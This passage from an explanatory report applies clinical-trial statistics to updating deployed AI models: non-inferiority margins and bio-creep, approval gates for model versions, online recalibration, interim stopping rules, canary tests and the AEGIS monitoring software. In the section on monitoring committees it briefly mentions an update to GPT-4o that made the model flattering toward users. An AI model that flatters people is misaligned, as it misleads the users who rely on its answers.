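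Antifungal drugs for patients with fever and very few white blood cells nearly went through such a chain. The first drug came into use in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which Fleming considers unreliable. A second drug matched it, with a 49% success rate for both. A third, voriconazole, did worse than the second (23.7% against 30.1%). The two trials defined success differently, so their rates are not comparable. The 95% interval for the difference between voriconazole and the second drug ran from −12 to −0.1 points, so voriconazole would have passed with a 15-point margin. An FDA advisory committee decided in 2001 that the evidence was inadequate. If the agency had accepted the wider margin, a fourth drug could have passed by being not much worse than voriconazole.

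Medical devices carry the same risk. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that many stent and heart valve trials had no clear benefit to offset a possible loss of effectiveness. It also warns of bio-creep when researchers test each generation of these devices only against the one before.

A worse treatment can pass a non-inferiority trial more easily if the trial is poorly run, because mixing up the two groups makes their results look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same would happen in an A/B test of two models if some users in the old version's group received answers from the new one.

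How often bio-creep happens in medicine is less clear. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated 1,000 chains of trials in each setting. Each chain began with a placebo trial, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which the new drug had to keep half of the standard drug's benefit. When a drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next, at most 6% of chains led to approval of a drug with little or no effect, and in many settings none did.

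The results were worse when the constancy assumption failed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45% along the chain. Up to 16.3% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials reduced this only to 10.2%. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about the older drug's benefit, the figure reached 48%. The chains that led to an ineffective drug tended to begin with a trial that, by chance, exaggerated the first drug's benefit.

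These simulations are only partly reassuring about software. In the main ones, an approved drug became the next comparator only if its estimated benefit was higher than the current standard's. An update rule that replaces the current model with any acceptable version doesn't have this protection.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, looked at the margins in 174 real trials. They assumed that 69% of the new treatments were at least slightly worse than the standard. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. On average across the trials, testing reduced the share of worse treatments from 69% to 52% among those that passed. If only half of the new treatments were worse to begin with, the average after testing was 36%. These results depend heavily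 on the starting assumption, which nobody can check directly, and many of the worse treatments would be only slightly worse.

One remedy is to keep going back to the start of the chain of comparisons. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, argues that researchers should base margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials, not only on a later comparison with another drug.

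### The last version, the first version or all of them

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested several ways of applying this reasoning to AI updates. They simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model. They measured each version's sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

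They compared six policies, with 50 simulated runs in each setting:

- Keep the original model locked.
- Accept every new version without a test.
- Test each new version against the last approved version, at a significance level of 5%.
- Test each new version against the original, also at 5%.
- Test each new version against all approved versions, with a fixed allowance for mistakes.
- Do the same, but increase the allowance when a version proves to be a real improvement.

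The table gives the sensitivity under each policy in four settings. The first two columns show the sensitivity of the model in use at the end. The last two show the average over the whole period, which reflects how quickly each policy let improvements through. Specificity results were similar, except that the locked model's specificity in the third setting was higher, at 0.688.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (end) | Proposals improve, then fall and rise (end) | Model retrained on more and more data (average) | Every proposal a large improvement (average) |
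|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Accept everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Test against last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Test against original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Test against all, fixed allowance | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Test against all, growing allowance | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

The first setting shows bio-creep. Each proposal was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. Each proposal therefore looked acceptable compared with the previous version, but after two replacements both measures had fallen. Testing only against the previous version let through almost nine replacements on average, and sensitivity ended at 0.715, compared with 0.788 for the locked model. This loss of 0.073 was larger than the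 0.05 that the test allowed in any one step. All policies that included the original in the comparison ended within about 0.01 of the locked model.

Testing only against the original has a different weakness. Once the model in use is well above the original, a much worse version can still pass, because it only has to be close to the original. If the hospital's system had risen from 80% to 90%, this policy could accept a version at 78%. In the second setting, the proposals improved for the first 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. The policy approved about 42 replacements and lost about half of the improvement, ending at 0.749, while the policies that tested against all approved versions ended at 0.799.

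Whether that breaks the rule depends on what the hospital promised. If it promised only to stay above the original model, it kept that promise, because a sensitivity of 0.749 is still better than the locked model's 0.697. Patients who had come to rely on the better version would disagree. The sepsis software of Afdideh and colleagues also compares every version with a fixed reference, so it could have the same weakness if later versions improve on that reference.

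Testing against the last version did slightly better than any other policy in the second setting, at 0.801. Its tests were less strict than those of the policies with an error allowance, so it approved good versions sooner. A company or regulator that knew future updates would mostly be good could choose this policy, but it did worst of the reported policies in the first setting.

The last two columns show the downside of the stricter policies. When the company retrained the same model on more and more data, every policy except the lock ended with a sensitivity above 0.95. But the policy that accepted everything reached that level much sooner and averaged 0.922, against 0.825 for the two strictest policies. Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies control bio-creep without large sacrifices. That fits the first two settings better than this one, where the strictest policies lowered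 average sensitivity by almost 0.1.

A simpler rule would require every version to be better than the last, as most of Meta's new versions were in live tests. But requiring improvement on every measure would block updates that make a model cheaper or fix a security flaw without changing its accuracy. It would also block small improvements that are hard to prove.

### Rationing the mistakes

At a significance level of 5%, a company that proposes 20 bad versions can expect up to one to get through. The two strictest policies address this by limiting mistakes over a whole series of updates. An approval is a mistake if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so gradual decline counts even if each step looked harmless.

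The policy with a fixed allowance limits the expected number of such mistakes to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. That also means that the chance of making one or more mistakes in the window is at most 20%. It works as follows:

1. Each new proposal receives a share of the allowance, and this share becomes the significance level for its tests. If a company proposes one version at every step and the shares are equal, each is about 1.3%.
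2. The gate tests the proposal against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and so on up to the current one. It stops at the first failure.
3. If the data are not yet sufficient, the gate can test again as more arrive, usually for up to five steps in these simulations. Since every extra look is another chance to pass by luck, the looks have to split the proposal's share between them.
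4. When a proposal's tests have dropped out of the 15-step window, its share becomes available again.

The many comparisons in the second step do not use up extra error allowance. Suppose a new version is acceptable compared with the first two approved versions but not the third. It can be approved only if it passes the third test by mistake, and the chance of that is no higher than the significance level. Adding more comparisons can only make approval harder. The gate uses only data collected after the company proposes the version, which keeps training and test data separate.

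Without a limited window, the gate would eventually use up its allowance and require stronger and stronger evidence until almost nothing could pass. With a window, a company gets the allowance back, but it can also keep making occasional mistakes forever. Feng and colleagues accept that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

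The other policy allows more mistakes when a version proves better than the last proven improvement, called a benchmark. It limits expected mistakes to 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks in the window), so if four new benchmarks are expected, the limit is one expected mistake. The policy counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could otherwise inflate the count by alternating between two nearly identical versions.

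The extra allowance made little difference. Even when every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 0.757 with it and 0.753 without it. Both policies made far fewer mistakes than allowed. In the first four settings, the expected number of mistakes in a window never rose above 0.04, so the gates were probably stricter than necessary.

Feng and colleagues studied only models that make predictions someone can later check. They left out systems that recommend treatments, like the hospital system in the example. Those systems are much harder to test on past cases.

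### When the best version keeps changing

The error limits depend on the patient population staying roughly the same, or at least on the models keeping the same ranking. To test what happens when neither condition holds, the last simulation made every model's performance rise and fall in a regular cycle, with each proposed model worse on average than the one in use.

The gate worked when all the models' performance rose and fell together. Final sensitivity was 0.651, almost the same as the locked model's 0.652. When the models' performance cycles were not synchronized, the gate failed because it approved some worse models while they were temporarily ahead. Final sensitivity was then 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the locked model.

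The final gap of 0.14 overstates the failure over the whole period, because the simulation happened to end when the locked model was doing unusually well. Average sensitivity was 0.687 with the gate and 0.712 with the locked model. The updates still broke the "never worse" rule, since the hospital would have been better off without them.

In practice, this might happen when the seasons change. Suppose a company trains a new model mainly on winter patients, many of whom have flu. The model beats the old one in a test that runs from December to February, so it meets the deployment rule and goes into use in March. By summer it is worse than the model it replaced. Testing it on more patients that winter would not have helped, because they would still have been winter patients.

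### Revising a model continuously

All the gates above choose between whole versions. Another approach is to use the old and new versions together and change how much weight each one gets. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) developed such a method for models that estimate a patient's risk of a disease. Two of the four researchers worked at the FDA.

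The original model stays locked, while the company retrains a second model as data arrive. The method combines their scores in a short formula:

log-odds of disease = θ₀ + θ₁ × (original model's score) + θ₂ × (retrained model's score)

At the start, θ₂ is zero, so only the original model counts. After each outcome, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability distribution over the three coefficients, giving more weight to values that predicted the outcomes well. If the retrained model keeps doing better, θ₂ rises and θ₁ falls. If retraining makes the model worse, these changes can reverse.

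To judge the result, the method uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient has the disease, a model that said 80% has a loss of 0.22 and one that said 20% has a loss of 1.61. Feng and colleagues then define two kinds of regret:

- Type I regret is how much higher the average loss is than it would have been with the locked model. If the revised model does better, Type I regret is zero.
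- Type II regret is how much higher the average loss is than with the best series of revisions that anyone could have chosen in hindsight.

A system that makes harmful changes has high Type I regret, and one that fails to make useful changes has high Type II regret. The names come from the two kinds of error in statistical testing. Locking the model brings Type I regret to zero but gives no protection when the world changes. The rule "never worse than the status quo" limits only Type I regret.

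For this method, Type I regret is at most of the order of (d/T) × log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of coefficients and T is the number of patients. With three coefficients, the expression is about 0.031 after 500 patients and 0.0044 after 5,000. The actual limit also depends on how much weight the method initially gives the original model, so a company can set that weight to get the protection it wants.

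Unlike the error limits for the update gates, this bound holds even if patients change over time or an opponent picks the worst possible sequence of outcomes. For example, suppose a simpler system starts with equal belief in two models and averages their predictions, shifting weight toward whichever has predicted better. The probability it gives to the whole series of outcomes is the average of the probabilities the two models give, so it is at least half of the original model's. The system's total log loss can therefore exceed the original's by at most log 2, or about 0.69, no matter how many patients there are. Over 1,000 patients, that is less than 0.001 each. The full method chooses among infinitely many combinations instead of two models, so the limit on its extra loss is higher, but that limit still grows only slowly with the number of patients.

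The bound on Type II regret has extra terms that grow with the distance between the starting coefficients and the best ones, and with how much the best ones change over time. A variant of the method is designed for such changes and adapts to them faster, but its Type I bound includes a term that does not shrink as more patients arrive. In most of the experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

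Feng and colleagues tried both on records of 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from June 2012 to December 2020. The models predicted which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, and 2,756 were. They trained the original model on the first 2,500 admissions, including 92 COPD cases, and used the next 1,000 to adjust it. They retrained a second model on all earlier data after every 270 admissions. They limited Type I regret to 5% of the locked model's initial loss.

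The table compares the results. The ranking score measures how well a model ranks patients with COPD above those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error measures how far the predicted risks are from the real ones, where 0 is ideal.

| Method | Ranking score | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked original | 0.904 | 1.526 | 0.099 |
| Original with adjusted risks | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
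| Retrained model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 | 0.078 |
| Original and retrained model combined | 0.924 | 0.429 | 0.071 |

The better ranking came from retraining, since the retrained model ranked equally well without the original. Combining the two models gave more accurate risk estimates and, unlike retraining alone, came with a guarantee. The original, locked model was also fairly easy to beat, because it had learned from only 92 cases while the later models could learn from many more.

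The guarantee covers the average over time, not each moment, so it is closest to the promise "on average by the end". In one simulation, the company suddenly began to retrain its second model on only the latest 30 patients, and that model became much less reliable. The combined predictions also got worse, and recovered only after enough outcomes had come in for the method to shift the weights. Over the whole period, the combined model still ranked patients better than the locked one, at 0.704 against 0.688 in the setting where the original was slowly declining. The guarantee is also for the average patient, and it covers a particular group only if the hospital runs the method separately for that group.

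The bound grows with d, the number of coefficients, so it is not useful for directly changing the millions of parameters in a large neural network. When the method combines the scores of two models using three coefficients, however, the models can be any size, because the guarantee applies to how the scores are combined and requires no assumptions about how either model works.

The comparison needs correct outcomes. If the model's warning leads doctors to test a patient for COPD, they are more likely to find it, and the prediction will seem more accurate than it was. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by using past records in which the model had no influence on care. A deployed system would have to deal with it, for example by withholding the prediction for some randomly chosen patients.

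### Learning how strict to be

An update gate can also learn from experience how quickly to approve new versions. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, developed a method for doing this when conditions change and the error limits from 2019 no longer hold. The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves almost every update, others require more evidence, and one makes no predictions and leaves every case to the doctor.

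Each strategy starts with the same weight. After every batch of cases, the method lowers each strategy's weight according to its loss, so the weights of the strategies with the highest losses shrink fastest. The weights determine how much influence each strategy has over which versions go into use and how often the system declines to make a prediction.

Declining carries a fixed penalty, which represents what is lost when doctors decide without the model. Feng proves that the method's expected average loss is at most that penalty plus a chosen margin, provided conditions do not change too much from one step to the next. The status quo here is therefore medical practice without AI, not an earlier version of the model.

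The guarantee was quite loose in the simulations. Feng set the penalty for declining equal to the first approved model's loss and the margin at 60% of that penalty, so the average loss could be up to 60% higher than the first model's without breaking the guarantee. The actual results were much better. In four settings with different patterns of change, the version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. It declined more often when conditions kept changing in ways that hurt new versions, and less often when conditions were stable.

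Feng's method did not perform best in either of two tests on real data. The first used a model that predicted in-hospital deaths, with records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston from 2009 to 2019. Over the ten years, the original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Accepting every quarterly update without a test gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, while Feng's method and repeated testing both stayed at around 0.08. The second test used Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018 to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text. A locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing did best, and Feng's method came close.

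In both cases a simpler strategy did at least as well, but nobody could have known in advance which one. Accepting every proposed model worked on the intensive care data because the retrained models were usually good, but it would have done badly in the 2019 simulation where the proposals slowly got worse. The intensive care data were also an easier test than real use. The curators had shifted the dates at random within a year to protect patients' privacy, which probably smoothed out some of the sudden changes that a gate would have to handle.

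## When should monitoring stop or reverse an update?

A version can pass its gate and still do worse than the baseline in use, because the test result was lucky or because conditions have changed since. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the two after release. They also need a stopping rule, a criterion fixed in advance for deciding from the data so far whether to end a trial or withdraw an update. Medical trials have faced this problem for decades, since doctors do not want to keep giving patients the worse of two treatments once the results show which is worse.

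### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose the hospital assigns each patient at random to the new version of its system or the old one, and the two are equally good. One test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the hospital runs the same test five times as results come in, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969. It would be 23% if each test used a separate group of patients, but it is lower here because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. The University of Washington course notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give a chance of 25% for 20 tests and 100% if the testing never ends.

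Clinical trials used to run this risk routinely. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyses of their results while still in progress. Of the 38 trials with a response about stopping rules, 22 had no stopping rule. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already argued in 1974 that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of looks at the data.

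### How trials set their boundaries

Pocock's solution was to use the same stricter significance level at every look. With five looks, a level of 1.58% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five looks, it rises from about 0.0005% to about 4.1%.

The table applies both to the hospital, assuming a success rate of around 80% and a planned total of 1,000 patients on each version. The middle columns show how many percentage points apart the two success rates must be to cross each boundary.

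| Patients on each version | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | False-alarm chance spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 | Under 0.001% |
| 400 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 0.08% |
| 600 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.8% |
| 800 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5% |

In the O'Brien–Fleming column, the boundary at every look is a gap of about 36 or 37 recoveries between the two groups, so crossing it takes a much larger difference in recovery rates after 200 patients than after 1,000. At the final look, the hospital needs only slightly more evidence than if it had never checked before. The Pocock boundary is easier to cross early but harder to cross at the end, and Pocock came to recommend against it, according to the University of Washington notes.

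The choice of boundary can decide the result. Pocock works through a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data. By the last look, tumors had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. That difference is significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, but it misses the Pocock boundary, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive. It would just have crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Researchers who could pick a boundary after seeing the data could have reported either result.

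Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, which is awkward if a meeting moves or patients arrive slowly. In 1983, Lan and DeMets suggested fixing how much of the total false-alarm chance a trial may have used up by each point, and working out the boundaries from that. Statisticians call this alpha spending, because alpha is their usual symbol for the significance level. (It has nothing to do with the tolerated loss, α.) The table's last column follows a popular spending plan that resembles O'Brien–Fleming. With a total of 5%, its formula is:

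chance spent = 4 × (1 − Φ(2.24/√t))

Here t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The University of Washington notes apply the same plan to a trial designed to end after 200 deaths, with a 2.5% chance of falsely declaring a benefit. The plan allowed only 0.003% of false-declaration risk by the first look, after 58 deaths, and a total of 0.25% by the second, after 110. At each look, the statistician sets the boundary to use up exactly the newly available amount.

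### Stopping for harm

Researchers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because stopping by mistake has different consequences in each case. When a trial stops for benefit, doctors may change how they treat everyone with the disease, so the evidence has to convince them. Patients in a trial stopped for harm usually go back to the treatment they would have had anyway. Good reason to think that a new treatment is no better than the existing one may also be enough to decline it, even without proof that it is dangerous.

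The hospital could therefore use an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit and a Pocock boundary for harm. After 200 patients, it would need an 18-point lead to declare the new version better, but could withdraw it for a shortfall of about ten points.

A trial can also stop for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke. The researchers planned for 1,400 patients but stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151. Of the patients on intensive control, 20.5% had a good outcome, against 21.6% on standard control. Stopping for futility does not add false alarms, but it can lead researchers to miss a real benefit.

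The argument for a lower bar is even stronger for software, since the old version is usually still available and switching back takes minutes. It is weaker when the update fixes a security flaw or when the old version is getting worse.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

Results are most likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance adds to the real effect, so trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate the effect. To estimate by how much, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. The reviewers who judged whether trials were similar enough to match did not see the results.

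Relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so lower is better. Across the 63 questions, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was on average 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment cut bad outcomes by 20%, the stopped trials would typically have found a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled. The gaps were largest where the stopped trials recorded fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap once the analysis allowed for the number of events.

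Statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of four letters with a reply. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that the study had sorted trials largely by their results and then found that the results differed. Suppose ten hospitals each test a version that is truly five points better. Two see an 11-point improvement after 400 patients each and stop. The other eight continue to 1,000 patients each and find an average improvement of 4.4 points. The early results look badly inflated next to the later ones, but the average across all patients is the true five points. Leaving out the two early trials gives 4.4, which is too low. On this view, dropping or discounting trials stopped early would bias the whole medical record against new treatments.

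Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that their study had also made a second comparison, which included the stopped trials in the pool. The ratio was then 0.85, so the stopped trials still showed larger effects. They also argued that research differs from the ideal case because journals prefer striking results and an early success can discourage the later trials that would have corrected it. The group held the same position in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013).

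Both sides accept that a single trial that stops early tends to overstate the benefit, and a company deciding on an update usually has only one test. It should expect the new version to do somewhat worse than the early result suggested, and measure it again before comparing later versions against it. But when the company estimates how much its updates help in general, it should count every test, including those that stopped early.

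The letters also disagree about ethics. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept that early results tend to overestimate the effect, but say that known methods can correct for this. Where lives are at stake, they see serious ethical concerns in assigning more patients to a clearly worse treatment just to measure the difference more precisely. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori answer that stopping a trial after few events is ethically problematic when doctors need an accurate estimate, for example because the new treatment has serious side effects.

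### What a monitoring committee judges

In medicine, a trial does not end automatically when its results cross a boundary. The decision usually starts with a data monitoring committee of three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. The committee typically meets once or twice a year and sees results that the researchers running the trial do not. It makes a recommendation, which the sponsor almost always accepts.

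The University of Washington notes describe a trial of AZT to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of the planned 636 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with 40 in the placebo group. This difference is well past either boundary for a trial at that stage. The committee still had to consider the welfare of the women and babies in the trial, and whether the result would lead doctors to change their practice.

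Committees also check whether data are missing and whether the trial is following its plan. They may have to weigh conflicting outcomes, as when a cancer drug shrinks tumors without helping patients live longer. Pocock also lists evidence from other trials, and concludes that the final decision has to be subjective, with the statistics as a primary factor. Ciolino and colleagues advise committees to treat boundaries as guides and not to review them in isolation.

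Part of the design is keeping interim results secret. Pocock warns that doctors who repeatedly see them may start to treat the trial differently, especially if one treatment is slightly ahead. At an AI company, the people who built an update may also be the ones who watch its results and decide whether to keep it. An outside committee would be too slow for a model that changes every few hours, but it could review a major release. For example, a committee could have weighed the good A/B results for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update against the expert testers' doubts.

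### Checking after every observation

Software companies often release a new version to a small, random group of users first and extend it to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call this a canary test. They want to catch a bad version within seconds, so they check far more often than any medical trial does.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix were repeatedly applying statistical tests designed to be used only once. To show the effect, they simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests at the 5% level gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. False alarms do harm even when an update is easy to reverse, because developers waste time looking for faults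 that don't exist and stop trusting the test.

Their solution uses confidence sequences. The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval holds only if the analyst calculates the interval once. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

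The simplest way to build one is to divide up the allowed error, as in alpha spending, but over an unlimited number of looks. The nth look receives 6/(π²n²) of the total. If the total is 5%, the first look gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the infinite series of shares adds up to 5%. Lindon and colleagues used a more efficient formula with the same guarantee, and it gave no false alarms in their simulation.

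Confidence sequences give wider intervals than methods designed for a single look. For instance, Netflix might want to know what share of users wait less than a second for a video to start. With 1,000 observations, the confidence sequence's 95% bounds are about 8.7 percentage points either side of the measured share. A comparable method for a single look gives 4.3 points, so the confidence sequence needs about four times as much data for the same precision. A few planned looks require much less extra data. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that one interim look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519. Netflix can easily collect the extra data for a confidence sequence, but a hospital with 1,000 patients would do better with planned looks.

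In one canary test at Netflix, the new version increased the median delay before videos started by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. The test detected this after about 65 seconds, and the version never went into general use. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds. The company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

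These tests compare the whole range of delays, not just the average. A version can leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits longer, which hurts users with slow connections most. Comparing the whole range brings the check a little closer to the promise "in every case", but the tests still compare groups of users and cannot identify which individuals are worse off.

Lindon and colleagues also needed a rule for stopping when the new version is fine, since otherwise the test might run forever. They end the test once the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance works like a non-inferiority margin, so a version cannot pass merely because the test had too little data to show harm. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) later shortened a canary test on streaming data by using other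 information about each device to account for some of the variation in the results.

### When going back is no remedy

Rolling back an update helps only if the earlier version still works. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment and both versions misread the new results, going back achieves nothing. AEGIS, the software that Afdideh and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore assesses the new version and the released one separately. In the sepsis test, the new version received one of four decisions, and these were the main conditions:

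- Reject: the new version catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set.
- Clinical review: it catches less than 66%, or falls more than 1.5 points below the first approved version.
- Conditional approval: between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs, such as vital signs, have shifted in the latest data.
- Approve: none of the above applies.

A separate alarm for the released version goes off if that version catches fewer than 65% of cases among the latest patients, if it does clearly worse on them than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

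Afdideh and colleagues used records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and set aside 4,067 of them as a fixed test set. The first six rounds used ordinary data from that hospital. AEGIS approved all six versions, which caught between 72.3% and 75.3% of cases. The researchers designed the next five rounds to produce particular decisions.

| New data | Cases caught by new version | Decision | Alarm about released version |
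|---|---|---|---|
| Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 100 patients with distorted measurements | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 3,000 ordinary patients | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 25,000 patients with wrong labels and added noise | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The third row shows a weakness in the fixed reference. At 69.7%, the new version was 2.6 points below the first approved one, well outside the tolerance. The researchers report that a simpler setup without the alarm would have sent it for clinical review. In the full system, AEGIS set that check aside because of the alarm about the released version. The researchers argue that a failing old version strengthens the case for deploying a new one. That is reasonable if the new version does better on the patients who caused the alarm, but a score on the fixed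 test set cannot show whether it does.

In the last row, going back would not help, because AEGIS rejected the new version while the released one was also failing. Afdideh and colleagues say this state calls for more than an ordinary rollback. Until someone finds the cause, the hospital would have to work without the system, if its doctors still have the skill to do so.

However, the test is weak evidence that AEGIS can recognize such a crisis. The researchers flipped the labels of 80% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of those without it, then judged the released version against these wrong labels, so even a perfect model would have failed. The run shows that the software follows its rules and that bad data can make a good model look bad. It also shows a limit of rollback. AEGIS added each batch to the training data whatever the decision, so the next version would still have learned from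 the 25,000 corrupted records after the rejection.

A second test, on software that outlines brain tumors in scans, used real differences between patients. The first scans came from patients who had already been treated, and later batches from patients who had not yet had surgery. As the model learned from the later scans, its score on a fixed set of scans from treated patients fell from 0.742 to 0.698, where 1 means perfect overlap with an expert's outline. AEGIS rejected all five versions after the best one. If it had allowed a drop of up to 0.019 at each step, it would have approved all five, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next, as in bio-creep.

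One of those five rejections also came with an alarm, triggered by a fall from 0.910 to 0.900 on new scans. Scores varied so much between scans that chance could easily explain the fall. Both figures came from the new versions that AEGIS was testing, so the alarm didn't depend on how the released model performed on the new scans.

### Harms that appear late or never

All these methods need outcomes, which take time in medicine. Levy and colleagues checked their model of 28-day COVID-19 survival after every 500 patients, using the latest 2,000, and updated it when the average gap between predicted and actual survival exceeded 0.03. But a surviving patient can't be included in that check until four weeks after admission. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, would release more than 130 versions before it had 28-day results for the first.

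While a trial waits for outcomes, more patients receive the treatment. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes blood clots after a stroke. The trial stopped early because results from the first 174 patients to complete 90 days of follow-up showed a benefit, but by then 221 had joined. If the procedure had been harmful, the other 47 would have faced the risk before anyone could have known.

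A monitor can get an earlier warning by watching inputs instead of outcomes. Afdideh and colleagues tested this on real data from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, their lower threshold detected every switch to the second hospital and gave no false alarms in 100 batches from the first. With batches of 200, it detected only 11% of the switches. Even a complete change of hospital never reached the 90% threshold for an alarm. This method also can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as when a new virus variant makes the same symptoms more dangerous.

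Rare harms are even harder to detect. If an update causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. If such reactions already happen at that rate and the update doubles it, the hospital would need around 235,000 patients on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. Keeping the first group small limits how many people a bad version can hurt, but makes rare harms almost impossible to detect before the full release.

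Reports of individual incidents can reveal some of these harms if someone suspects the software, but they are little use for detecting gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues, which examined 943 reports to the FDA about 823 AI devices and found the reporting system inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A slow loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event. If the hospital's success rate slipped from 80% to 78%, each additional failure would look like one of the 20 in every 100 that doctors already expect.

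## What do adaptive clinical trials teach about learning while treating people?

To find out whether a new version of its system is better, the hospital has to use it for some patients and keep others on the old one. If the test is split evenly, half of the patients get the worse version. Medicine usually justifies this by equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. While that uncertainty lasts, a doctor who assigns treatments at random is not knowingly putting anyone at a disadvantage.

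On the strictest reading, the individual doctor has to be uncertain which treatment is better, so even a hunch would be a reason to stop randomizing. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed judging uncertainty across the medical community instead. Under his version, clinical equipoise, a trial can continue as long as informed experts disagree, even if each of them has a favorite treatment.

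Equipoise is more permissive than the conservative bandit methods, which required the hospital to treat 19 patients with existing practice before it could try an unknown treatment on one. It would allow the new treatment for the first patient if experts had no good reason to think it worse. But those experts would usually have laboratory results and earlier trials, while a learning system that picks an untried action often has no comparable evidence.

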